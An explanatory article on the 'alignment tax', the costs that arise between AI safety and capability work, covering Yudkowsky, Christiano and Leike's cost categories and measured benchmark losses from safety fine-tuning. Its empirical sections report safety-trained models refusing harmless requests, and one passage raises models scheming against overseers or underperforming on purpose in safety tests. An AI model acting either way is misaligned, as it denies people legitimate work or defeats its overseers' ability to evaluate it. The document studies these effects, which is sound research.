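# The alignment tax and the safety costs of AI capability progress

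## Three costs that arise between safety work and capability work

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) try to make their systems more capable and, with varying effort, safer. Often the two aims go together. For example, a customer-service program that invents refund policies is both a poor product and an unsafe one. But each kind of work can also hinder the other. A developer who aligns a system, so that it behaves as people intend, may end up with a weaker or later product than a rival who doesn't. This loss is called the alignment tax. Rapid progress in capabilities may leave safety researchers less time to study one generation of systems before the next arrives. Safety research also sometimes produces methods that make AI systems more capable, which speeds up the development whose risks it addresses.

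Researchers disagree about how large these costs are, and part of the disagreement comes from the words.

### Capability research, safety research and alignment

Capability research aims to expand what AI systems can do. Some of it serves a single application, such as reading X-rays, but the arguments about safety mostly concern *general capabilities*, which are abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction that raise performance across most tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tie the term to typical tasks because of the no free lunch theorem, which shows that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every task that one could define. Their examples include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and making a series of decisions in typical environments.

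AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describe technical safety research as work "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". They sort it into four areas:

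- risk assessment, which asks how likely and how severe a harm is;
- development, meaning safety methods that engineers apply before release;
- control, which covers monitoring and intervention after release;
- societal resilience, or preparing society for the failures and misuse that get through anyway.

Alignment is one part of AI safety. Casper and colleagues define it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and say the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term for work on hazards in the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power, alongside work on withstanding attacks, spotting hazards and the institutions around a model. In this usage, a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve gas is safety work but not alignment work, because it can make a product safer without changing the model behind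 it.

Not everybody uses "alignment" this way. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates two questions that people often conflate: which object should be aligned, and what properties it must have to count as aligned. On this analysis, much of the disagreement is about the object. One common usage takes the object to be the system's ability at particular tasks, so an AI is aligned if it does what its users want, and aligning it means making it better at those tasks. A coding assistant that honestly tries to repair a program and fails would then be misaligned, though someone thinking of dishonesty and power-seeking would call it incompetent. Any claim about the alignment tax depends on this choice, because alignment can hardly reduce task performance if "aligned" means "good at the task".

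The people who do safety work and capability work also overlap. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduced its guest Paul Christiano as a researcher who had taken a doctorate in learning theory, run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center. Dan Hendrycks devised the GELU, a mathematical function that many neural networks now use, shortly before he turned to safety research. Contributors to the Singapore agenda include staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and ByteDance, all of which build AI models and compete to sell them.

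Safety work and capability work also overlap in their methods. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, makes models more accurate and, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out, also helps with several safety goals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer, can make it more generally capable, because people prefer smarter models. Capable models have also become safety tools. Casper and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. Classifying a given researcher, team or technique as either safety or capability is therefore harder than the two terms suggest.

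### How an externality works

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than whoever chose it. Factory smoke is the textbook example, because the neighbours breathe it and the factory's accounts don't include the harm.

Suppose a project earns its maker 10, costs the maker 6 and costs other people 8. The maker gains 4 and goes ahead, but the total cost is 14, so everyone together loses 4. This can happen even if the maker is neither careless nor ill-willed, because the maker's decision leaves out the 8. In the 1920s the economist Arthur Pigou proposed that the state tax such harm at its full cost. A tax of 8 would raise the maker's own costs to 14, and the maker would drop the project.

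If the harm to others were 3 instead of 8, the total cost would be 9 and people as a whole would be better off by 1, although the others would still be worse off by 3. So showing that an action has an external cost is not enough to show that it should stop. That depends on the size of the cost and the benefits of the action.

External benefits distort decisions in the opposite direction. A firm tends to do too little of the research that rivals can use for free, which may include some safety research. Casper and colleagues do see room for cooperation here and compare it with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards.

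### Who causes each cost, and who pays

| Cost | Who causes it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tax | The developer who aligns a system | The same developer, in performance, money, effort or time |
| Cost of capability progress to safety research | Those who advance capabilities | Largely others: safety researchers, and people who depend on their results |
| Capabilities externality | Those who do safety research | Anyone exposed to the risks of faster AI development |

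The alignment tax is not an externality at first, because the developer who decides whether to align a system also bears the tax, as with the 6 in the example. The name can cause confusion with Pigou's tax, which a state levies on whoever does the harm, whereas no authority levies the alignment tax and it falls on the developer who takes care. If a developer declines to bear it, the developer saves money or months, while users and bystanders share the risk from the unaligned system. The tax can also be negative. If aligning a system makes it perform better than its unaligned baseline, the developer has a commercial reason to do it.

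Capability progress harms safety research mainly by leaving it less time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, treats safety knowledge as a stock. What researchers learn this month about aligning, inspecting and testing AI models still gives protection when stronger ones arrive. Faster progress brings those stronger models while the stock is still small.

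The model measures protection as a fall in the *hazard rate*, the current chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe within that year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Every month of research lowers the hazard rate from then on, but according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, nobody has measured how much safety research lowers it.

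A developer who moves faster may bear some of this cost, since many developers employ their own safety researchers. Researchers elsewhere also lose time, but have no say in the release date. The phrase "alignment externality" has no settled meaning, but it fits the view that capability progress imposes costs on safety research that the developers making the progress do not bear. Whether the net effect is a cost is debatable, because progress also gives safety researchers stronger models to study and better tools for studying them.

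Lost research time is also different from added danger, though haste may produce both. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the danger a *hazard externality*. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the catastrophe risk that its speed adds. A catastrophe would harm the company along with everyone else, whereas the factory owner in the textbook example of an externality may live upwind of the pollution.

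The capabilities externality comes from safety research itself. Suppose a researcher trains a model to detect its own mistakes, and the training method also makes the model better at mathematics. Other developers can use the method in their next models, whether or not they care about detecting mistakes. Hendrycks and Mazeika call such gains in general capability "capabilities externalities". They can be a cost to others, a benefit, or both, because others also get to use the better models, and greater capability can make a system safer as well as more dangerous.

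A single result can count under two of these headings. If a method both aligns a model and raises its general performance, the developer welcomes the gain as a negative alignment tax, while someone worried about the pace of AI development can count the same gain as a capabilities externality.

### Differential technological development

Much of the concern about these side effects draws on an older idea, *differential technological development*, which is the aim of advancing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones, whatever the overall pace. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002 in an analysis of existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently cut short its prospects.

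Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with a weapon that copies itself, a single breach could be fatal. People can, however, affect the rate at which different technologies develop and, potentially, their sequence. He therefore wanted to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

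On this view, a vaccine that exists a year before an engineered virus is worth far more than the same vaccine a year after it, even if the world ends up with the same two inventions. Bostrom classed developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, but counted them as an advantage when they were made by countries one trusts to be responsible.

In that original statement, Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth *promoting*. He granted that it was dangerous, but thought people would have to face those dangers eventually. He also thought an early superintelligence could help against other threats, especially nanotechnology. Twenty years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika cited the same work in a narrower argument about AI research. They expected other researchers to go on advancing general capabilities, and argued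 that safety researchers should improve safety relative to those capabilities.

The main ideas appeared one at a time. Bostrom set out differential technological development in 2002. The AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *aligning adds time* (2017) that a careful project would need considerably longer than one that took every shortcut. Christiano spoke of an "alignment tax" in an August 2019 talk and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. That talk is the earliest use recorded in Wiktionary's entry for the term. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote about capabilities externalities in 2022.

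## What an alignment tax is

The term "alignment tax" originally referred to an estimate of added development time. Later writers used it for other costs as well, and applied it to chatbots in addition to the far more powerful systems in the original argument. People who argue about the alignment tax may therefore mean different costs.

### From added time to a tax

In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) compared two projects building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most mental work. The projects have the same ideas about capabilities and similar computing power. The careless project takes every shortcut and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence. The careful one hurries where it can, but keeps its chance of success above 25 percent. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50 percent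 more serial time or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is calendar time for steps that must follow one another, so extra staff can't shorten it. If the careless project takes two years, the careful one would normally take at least three, and if the careless project takes six, the careful one would take at least eight.

He argued partly by comparison with other fields. By his account, NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, and surgeons would surely work faster if their patients were large plants and they were allowed to kill one in ten. He also argued that the builders of a new kind of system don't know which part will fail, so they have to strengthen everything. On the Space Shuttle, the parts that failed were the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. He expected an AI project to need extra modules for monitoring, longer tests,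 and people to approve every major step. He also expected it to avoid rented cloud computers, because it couldn't trust the provider with its code.

These comparisons support the direction of the claim better than the number. The multiples range from 1.5 to 100, and all come from fields where engineers already knew what a safe result looked like. Another objection is that a careless developer of a commercial product also has to spend time on alignment, because customers won't pay for a program that ignores them. This objection doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's exact claim, since his careless project has no customers to satisfy, but it matters for anyone who applies his 50 percent figure to a chatbot.

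If he is right, a careful group needs a head start. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* says the lead must be more than a year, and that the group will lose it at once unless it keeps its ideas secret.

*AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) places the tax on a map of what it would take to "make AI go well", which Christiano drew for a talk that August. On the map, alignment means *intent alignment*, in which an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it sometimes fails. Competence and coping with AI's effects on society are separate branches. Rohin Shah, who summarised the talk for the Alignment Newsletter, noted in a comment on *AI alignment landscape* that the tax applies only to the alignment branch. The work of making a system more competent is therefore not part of the tax on Christiano's map. Shah expected that coping with AI's effects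 would also take extra work, though perhaps not technical work.

At one extreme, the alignment tax is zero, so developers lose nothing by aligning a system and have no reason to release an unaligned one. *What is an alignment tax?* describes the other extreme, where an aligned system would "take forever to develop, require infinite compute, or be completely useless", leaving people to choose between an unaligned system and none. Most researchers expect something in between. But the tax becomes prohibitive for a particular developer long before it becomes infinite, once that developer would rather release the unaligned system.

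Christiano distinguished between paying the alignment tax and reducing it. For the first response, the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term mentions persuading individual developers to pay and coordinating groups of them to pay together. Shah placed much of AI policy under this response, since better coordination makes developers more able to pay. Technical researchers can reduce the tax by improving algorithms that are easy to align until they compete with the rest, or by finding ways to align the algorithms that developers already use. The two responses work together, because developers need less persuasion to pay a smaller tax.

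### Performance, development and delay

Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, split the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His main example was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with RLHF to follow instructions.

An aligned model has a *performance tax* on a capability if it scores lower on that capability than the unaligned model does. A model can have a performance tax on translation but not on arithmetic.

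A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost didn't depend on the model's size, so aligning a model ten times larger would have taken a similar effort. If alignment costs 10 percent of a small model's budget, the same work is only 1 percent of the budget for a model that costs ten times as much to develop. Leike thought the opposite probably happens in practice, because an expensive model justifies a bigger alignment team.

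A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned well enough to release. The steps of RLHF have to be done in order. Staff collect prompts and example answers and train the model on them. Then they collect people's comparisons of answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, use its predictions to train the first model, and evaluate the result. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to get a pretty good model within three months.

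Yudkowsky's original claim was only about time. Developers can often trade one kind of tax for another, for example by training for an extra month to recover a lost benchmark score, so a low figure for one kind means little without the other two.

### Turning lost performance into a percentage

A few lost points on a benchmark have no obvious price. Leike's solution was to measure them in inference compute, which is the computing a model does each time it answers. If the aligned model needs T percent more of it to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax on that capability is T percent. As a formula,

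T = 100 × (C_aligned / C_baseline − 1),

where each C is the average compute per task at which that model reaches the score Z.

His examples use *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and a selection step keeps the best. If the aligned model always has to write two answers to match one from the baseline, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100 percent.

In his other example, the aligned model needs best-of-4 on 10 percent of tasks. Its average compute is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the baseline, so the tax is 30 percent. Leike gave 40 percent because he multiplied 4 by 10 percent, which counts all four answers as extra even though the unaligned model also writes one. A reader of *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a post that excerpts the article, pointed out the error.

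Unlike benchmark scores, this measure lets a developer compare a safety method's effect with an electricity bill. But it leaves out the compute needed to pick the best of the four answers. Extra compute also can't recover every loss. If a model always refuses to answer a mining engineer's question about explosives, generating four answers doesn't help. The formula gives no finite tax for that question, although the commercial loss may be small because few customers ask it. Each capability also has its own tax, so an overall figure depends on how much weight each capability gets.

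### Why 10 percent can be too much and 1,000 percent affordable

Leike thought that in a competitive market even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive. Several companies sell similar language models, and business customers who connect their own software to a model can easily switch. A company that charges 10 percent more for the same results could lose many of them in the long run. He pointed to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose safety restrictions hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them than DALL·E 2. He conceded that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways.

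The 10 percent is his judgement of the market, not a measurement. It is most plausible when the products are otherwise nearly identical, since customers who also care about reliability or avoiding a scandal may accept a higher price. Even a monopolist faces some pressure, because it earns less from a weaker model, spends money on alignment, and loses the income the unaligned version would have earned in the meantime. Economic models of competition include the same trade-off. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, for example, a developer can't spend on performance what it spends on safety.

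Leike thought a much higher tax would be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to win customers and only their total cost matters. Suppose that, before any tax, the computing for this research would cost 1 percent as much as developing the next AI model. A tax of 1,000 percent would add another 10 percent of the development cost, for a total of 11 percent. That is a lot of money, but a developer could pay it.

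The result depends heavily on the 1 percent. Leike wrote that even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. With the same 1 percent, a tax that size would bring the bill to 101 percent of the development cost, about as much as building a second model. He added that the tax must not grow much from one generation of models to the next, or it will compound. For instance, a 50 percent tax that compounds over five generations multiplies the cost by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

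Leike also considered a case in which researchers need to find a solution only once because it keeps working however capable AI becomes. If finding it costs X dollars and humanity can raise Y dollars in time, success depends only on whether Y exceeds X. A tax that raises X therefore changes the outcome only if X was already close to Y. Delay creates a different problem because, he wrote, if alignment research falls behind capabilities, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he called a very difficult coordination problem.

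A heavy tax on a small share of the work may be bearable in a commercial product as well. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) argues that people who object to expensive safety measures usually assume that developers apply them to every action. He suggests reserving costly, specialised systems for the less than 1 percent of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. The average overhead is then the share of such tasks times the extra cost of each. If 1 percent of tasks cost 11 times as much as usual, the overhead is 0.01 × 10, or 10 percent, the figure Leike feared. At 100 times the usual cost, it is 99 percent. Concentrating the tax therefore helps a great deal, but the overhead can still be large. Someone must also recognise the dangerous tasks beforehand. Checking every task adds a cost to all of them, and the ordinary system handles any dangerous task that the check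 misses.

### The choice of baseline

All of these figures come from comparing an aligned model with an unaligned one, and it is often unclear which unaligned model is the right baseline. The obvious candidate is the *base model*, the model straight after pretraining, but hardly anybody wants to use one. It only continues the text it is given, so it may answer a question with more questions. Leike reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and he thought they probably still would if OpenAI spent much more compute on the base models.

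*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) builds on this comparison and treats RLHF as an early example of a negative tax, because GPT-4 is both far more useful and more aligned than its base model. It adds that the leading developers all adopted RLHF, probably because they needed it to compete and not out of concern about catastrophe.

A commenter on the post objected that the comparison counts gains from helpfulness training as benefits of alignment. A developer who didn't care about harm could also use RLHF, telling raters to reward helpful answers whether or not they were harmful. Suppose the base model scores 50 on some measure of usefulness, a helpful-only model 80, and a model that is both helpful and harmless 77. The aligned model scores 27 points higher than the base model but 3 points lower than the helpful-only model. The post's defenders replied that RLHF changes a model's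 behaviour far more than refusals do. That is true, but it doesn't show how much usefulness is lost by training for harmlessness.

For a developer deciding whether to align a product, the helpful-only model is the better baseline, because that is what the developer would otherwise sell. The commenter concluded that the tax can't fall below zero. There is a good argument for this if the alignment method already exists and everybody knows about it, because a developer who cares only about performance will use any method that raises it, so the gain belongs in the baseline. But alignment research can also find a new method and produce a gain that nobody would otherwise have had, so the tax can be negative when it is measured for the research.

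Another commenter used a different baseline, what else the money could have bought. Suppose a million dollars spent on alignment work raises a model's score by two points, and the same amount spent on extra pretraining would have raised it by five. By this baseline, the developer has given up three points even though the model improved.

The 2024 post also differs from Yudkowsky's article in the kind of AI it concerns. A commenter pointed out that alignment work can make today's AI more useful on average while safe transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, remains harder to build than the dangerous kind. The post's defenders accepted this. GPT-4's advantage over its base model is evidence about the usefulness of present products, but it provides very little evidence about whether a careful AGI project would need two more years.

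### Which alignment the tax pays for

The tax also depends on what alignment means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* distinguishes three ideals of alignment. *Task Reliability* treats alignment as doing tasks well. Under *Social Judiciousness*, a system is misaligned if its use creates or worsens harmful trends in society. *Takeover Avoidance* is about future AI systems that might pursue goals against human interests and escape control.

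A recommendation system might get people to click on as many videos as possible while making them more addicted and more polarised. If its developer wants clicks, the system does well on Task Reliability and has no alignment tax left on that measure. Making it socially judicious could lose the developer many of those clicks.

Hallucinations, confident false statements by a language model, are a harder case. Reducing them makes a model more reliable and may keep misinformation from spreading, which looks like a negative tax. But *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* notes that researchers worried about AI takeover may object, because a model with a better grasp of facts, including facts about its own situation, could also be better at scheming against its overseers or deliberately underperforming in a safety test. These researchers wouldn't count the change as alignment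 unless other safeguards came with it, so they wouldn't consider the performance gain a negative tax. The paper leaves the question of how often this happens to future experiments.

Some methods do well on all three ideals. Filtering a model's training data, for example, may help against both takeover and social harm with little loss of the capabilities that matter for Task Reliability. In such cases the choice of ideal hardly affects the tax. Some people think the ideals rarely conflict. In reply, the paper reports finding no published argument that they broadly agree, which leaves open how common the conflicts are.

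### A tax that changes with capability

The Alignment Forum's wiki entry warns that the word "tax" can mislead readers into thinking only of money. The word also misleadingly suggests a rate that stays the same from year to year.

Many researchers speak instead of "solving" alignment, after which safety would take no extra resources. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) reconciles the two ideas by letting the tax depend on how capable the technology is. If safety takes 20 percent of resources at every level of capability, developers face a permanent tax. If the share climbs to 60 percent and then falls to almost nothing, they have in effect solved the problem once they are past the peak. The share could also stay near zero for years and then rise steeply.

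Cars illustrate how the last of these could happen. Better brakes made early cars both safer and more useful, since nobody would buy a car without working brakes. A device that holds a modern car to the speed limit may also save lives, but it slows drivers down and many don't want it. A developer who has so far found only safety measures that, like brakes, make the product more useful could easily conclude that all safety measures do.

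### The price of a method that nobody has invented

Leike expected the methods that align current models to stop working at some point. RLHF depends on human judgement, and people will struggle to judge work that is too hard for them. He wanted to use AI evaluators to help train models that do such work, but the infrastructure to do this well was still under development. Shortening RLHF from nine months to three therefore doesn't show how long it will take to align a model whose work people can't check.

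Researchers who study AI takeover have a similar difficulty. They don't have superhuman systems to experiment on, so they use what *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* calls proxies, such as whether a present-day model seems to have desirable preferences. An experiment can measure the alignment tax of satisfying a proxy, but the tax of avoiding takeover may be higher or lower.

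Even afterwards, what developers spent doesn't show how much they needed to spend. Suppose a developer skips a $50 million precaution against a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would do more than $5 billion of damage. If nothing goes wrong, the developer has saved money by luck, and the precaution would still have been worth its price.

It can still be useful to estimate the tax on a future method. Engineers estimate the cost of unbuilt bridges and rockets from similar projects, and Yudkowsky did much the same. But such estimates need wide margins, and they should separate the cost of finding a method from the cost of using it. Leike made this distinction when he said that the search for a permanent solution shouldn't count towards the cost of aligning today's models, which don't need one. For AI systems that nobody yet knows how to align, the tax is prohibitive for now, since no amount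 of spending can produce an aligned version. If researchers find a method, the remaining tax will be the cost of applying it, which could be small.

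## What alignment has cost in measured performance

Researchers can measure the tax of existing alignment methods directly, usually by testing a model before and after aligning it. Some models have lost two thirds of their score on reasoning tests, others have lost a few points or nothing, and a few have improved. Most of these figures are differences in benchmark scores, so they measure only what Leike called the performance tax.

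### From prompts to human feedback

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic made an early comparison in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). One of their alignment methods was to begin every task with a prompt that presented the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it lowered scores slightly, by an amount that hardly depended on the model's size. Training the model to behave as if the prompt were always there lowered scores by a similar amount. The researchers concluded that the prompt may confuse small models but has little effect on large ones.

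In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found a similar pattern with RLHF. It made their small models worse at many tasks. Their two largest models improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and performed about as well as before when it contained some. If this always held, tests on small models would exaggerate the tax on large ones.

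OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known case from this period. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, with 175 billion, on the kind of prompts OpenAI received. A model's compute per word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so on Leike's compute measure the tax was about 100 × (1.3/175 − 1), or −99 percent. But this figure mainly reflects how badly GPT-3 followed instructions.

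InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on public language benchmarks. The losses, for example in reading comprehension and translation, were larger before OpenAI mixed pretraining data into RLHF, so that the model kept training on text prediction while it learned human preferences. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that this remedy takes more computing and that developers have to find the right proportion of old and new data.

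Another remedy, called *model merging*, is to average the model's weights, or parameters, from before and after alignment. If a weight was 0.2 before and 0.6 after, an equal average sets it to 0.4. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. They found that RLHF had reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Model merging worked best among the remedies they compared, but it didn't remove the loss completely. It may also undo some of the alignment, since it moves every weight back towards its value before alignment.

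### Refusal training in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, specialised set of examples, and they used two sets of 1,000. The DirectRefusal examples all have the same reasoning, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contain long reasoning about each request before the refusal.

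They measured reasoning as the average score on three tests: AIME24 (30 competition maths problems), GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 maths problems). They measured safety by asking 1,000 harmful questions and using another model to count the harmful answers.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
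| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much more likely to give harmful answers. Safety training with SafeChain removed about half of them and lowered accuracy by 7 points. DirectRefusal removed nearly all of them but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The model lost accuracy even though it was larger than one of the two Anthropic models that had improved with RLHF.

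Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results for two other 32-billion-parameter models were less uniform, and one model lost performance without becoming safer. SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. It lowered LIMO's score by 8 points, yet LIMO's harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

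Some of the measured loss comes from models refusing to answer. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on safe responses to about 4,000 harmful requests. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 54.5 to 9.3 percent. Random guessing would score about 25 percent because each question has four options, and a model that had only forgotten the material shouldn't do much worse. Mou and colleagues read the answers of the models whose scores had collapsed in this way and found that these models often refused harmless instructions.

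Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured unnecessary refusals in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* using XSTest, which contains harmless requests that look dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 answered all of them before safety training, but only half after training on 1,000 DirectRefusal examples. Training on just ten examples caused a similar drop and raised the model's average score on three safety tests from 38 to 89 percent. Xie and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model could already distinguish harmful requests, and that the training mostly activated this ability. If so, hundreds of the refusals in a thousand-example training set may be unnecessary.

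### How learning to refuse can damage reasoning

In fine-tuning, a training program gives the model a question together with a desired response, and changes the weights to make that response more probable. It does this by reducing a quantity called the *loss*:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log f_θ(rᵢ, aᵢ | xᵢ).

θ stands for all the model's weights, and f_θ is the probability the model assigns to the reasoning rᵢ and answer aᵢ given question xᵢ. The sum runs over all N examples.

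The damage can then happen in three steps. First, the loss is largest where the desired response is least like the model's own writing. A word the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds −ln 0.5, or 0.7, to the loss, while a word it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. DirectRefusal contains many low-probability words for a reasoning model, which normally writes hundreds of words before it answers but here must stop after one sentence. Second, these words change the weights the most. Third, the model uses the same weights to solve maths problems, so it starts to write differently there too, and its solutions get worse.

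Xie and colleagues looked for this drift by comparing the wording and meaning of the model's answers to maths problems before and after safety training. As they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples to 600, the new answers became less like the old ones and accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. They then had the model restate the reasoning and refusals in its own words and trained it on the restatements. When a restatement rambled or commented on the task, they kept the original.

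Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests. Its average fell to 18.5 percent after training on the original DirectRefusal data, but only to 48.7 percent after training on the restated version. Restating the data thus avoided about three quarters of the alignment tax, while the average on the three safety tests was slightly lower, at 96.3 percent instead of 99.5. With another data set, STAR-1, restating recovered only 3 of the 17 points that the model had lost. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 68.4 percent on the reasoning tests before safety training, 47.0 after training on the original DirectRefusal data and 60.1 after training on the restated data.

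These results support the explanation but don't prove it. Restating a one-sentence thought may also make it longer, and longer reasoning in the training data could itself protect the model. The size of the effects is also uncertain, because Xie and colleagues report 16.4 percent accuracy after training on 600 original examples in one experiment and 29.0 percent for what appears to be the same condition in another. But the explanation fits the result for the DeepSeek model, which lost only 1 point after training on SafeChain. The SafeChain data came from a related DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues had already guessed that this similarity helped.

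### Removing the harmful part of a training step

Sun, Zhang and colleagues treat the problem as one of *continual learning*, in which a model learns something new and forgets what it knew. They define the tax as a difference between two scores,

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre the weights before safety training and θ_safe the weights after it.

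The method changes each training step. A *gradient* gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, which reduces the loss. Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient of its safety loss is (−3, 4), and the gradient of its loss on some ordinary tasks, the reference loss, is (1, 0). An ordinary safety step of size η moves the weights by η(3, −4). To a first approximation, the safety loss falls by 25η and the reference loss rises by 1 × 3η + 0 × (−4η) = 3η, so the model becomes safer but worse at ordinary tasks.

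*Gradient projection* removes the part of the safety gradient that lies along the reference gradient, which leaves (0, 4). The step is now η(0, −4). The reference loss stays where it was, and the safety loss falls by 16η instead of 25η. With several kinds of ordinary task, the formula is

g̃ = g − U(Uᵀg),

where g is the safety gradient, g̃ is what remains of it, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions, each of length 1, that together cover all the reference gradients.

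Sun, Zhang and colleagues used two reference directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and found that 100 to 200 examples were enough to estimate each. The directions shift as the weights change, so the researchers recalculated them every few steps. Without this recalculation, the model lost as much factual accuracy as it did without the method. The method protects only what the reference examples cover, and the model still lost much of its factual accuracy when the researchers used only the helpfulness direction.

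They tested the method on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B with 10,000 safety examples and compared it with several other remedies. In the table, the safety average covers four tests and the general-ability average covers six, with each test weighted equally. The tax is the fall in the general-ability average.

| Training | Safety average | General average | Tax (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 | – |
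| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.4 | 53.7 | 3.3 |
| Averaging the weights | 73.6 | 55.5 | 1.5 |
| Mixing in general data | 68.4 | 52.0 | 4.9 |
| Low-rank training | 88.1 | 52.5 | 4.5 |
| Gradient projection | 83.1 | 55.7 | 1.2 |

Gradient projection removed more than half of the tax and lowered safety by about 2 points. Averaging the weights preserved nearly as much general ability but lowered safety by 12 points. Mixing in general data, the kind of remedy that had worked for InstructGPT, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both general ability and safety in this experiment. With this method, general ability fell most on GPQA and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by about 11 points each.

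The paper's headline result, a rise in "average gain" from 33.9 with ordinary fine-tuning to 39.1 with projection, needs more caution. The figure averages percentage changes, so small changes to low scores have a large influence. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model originally got about 3 percent right. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 0.8 percent, a fall of 76 percent, and projection restored it to 3.6 percent. That recovery of under 3 points accounts for more than the entire rise in the average gain. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual tests.

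The method also took longer to train, 2 hours 56 minutes compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. In Leike's terms, the method reduces the performance tax by adding to the development tax. Mixing in general data took even longer, just over four hours.

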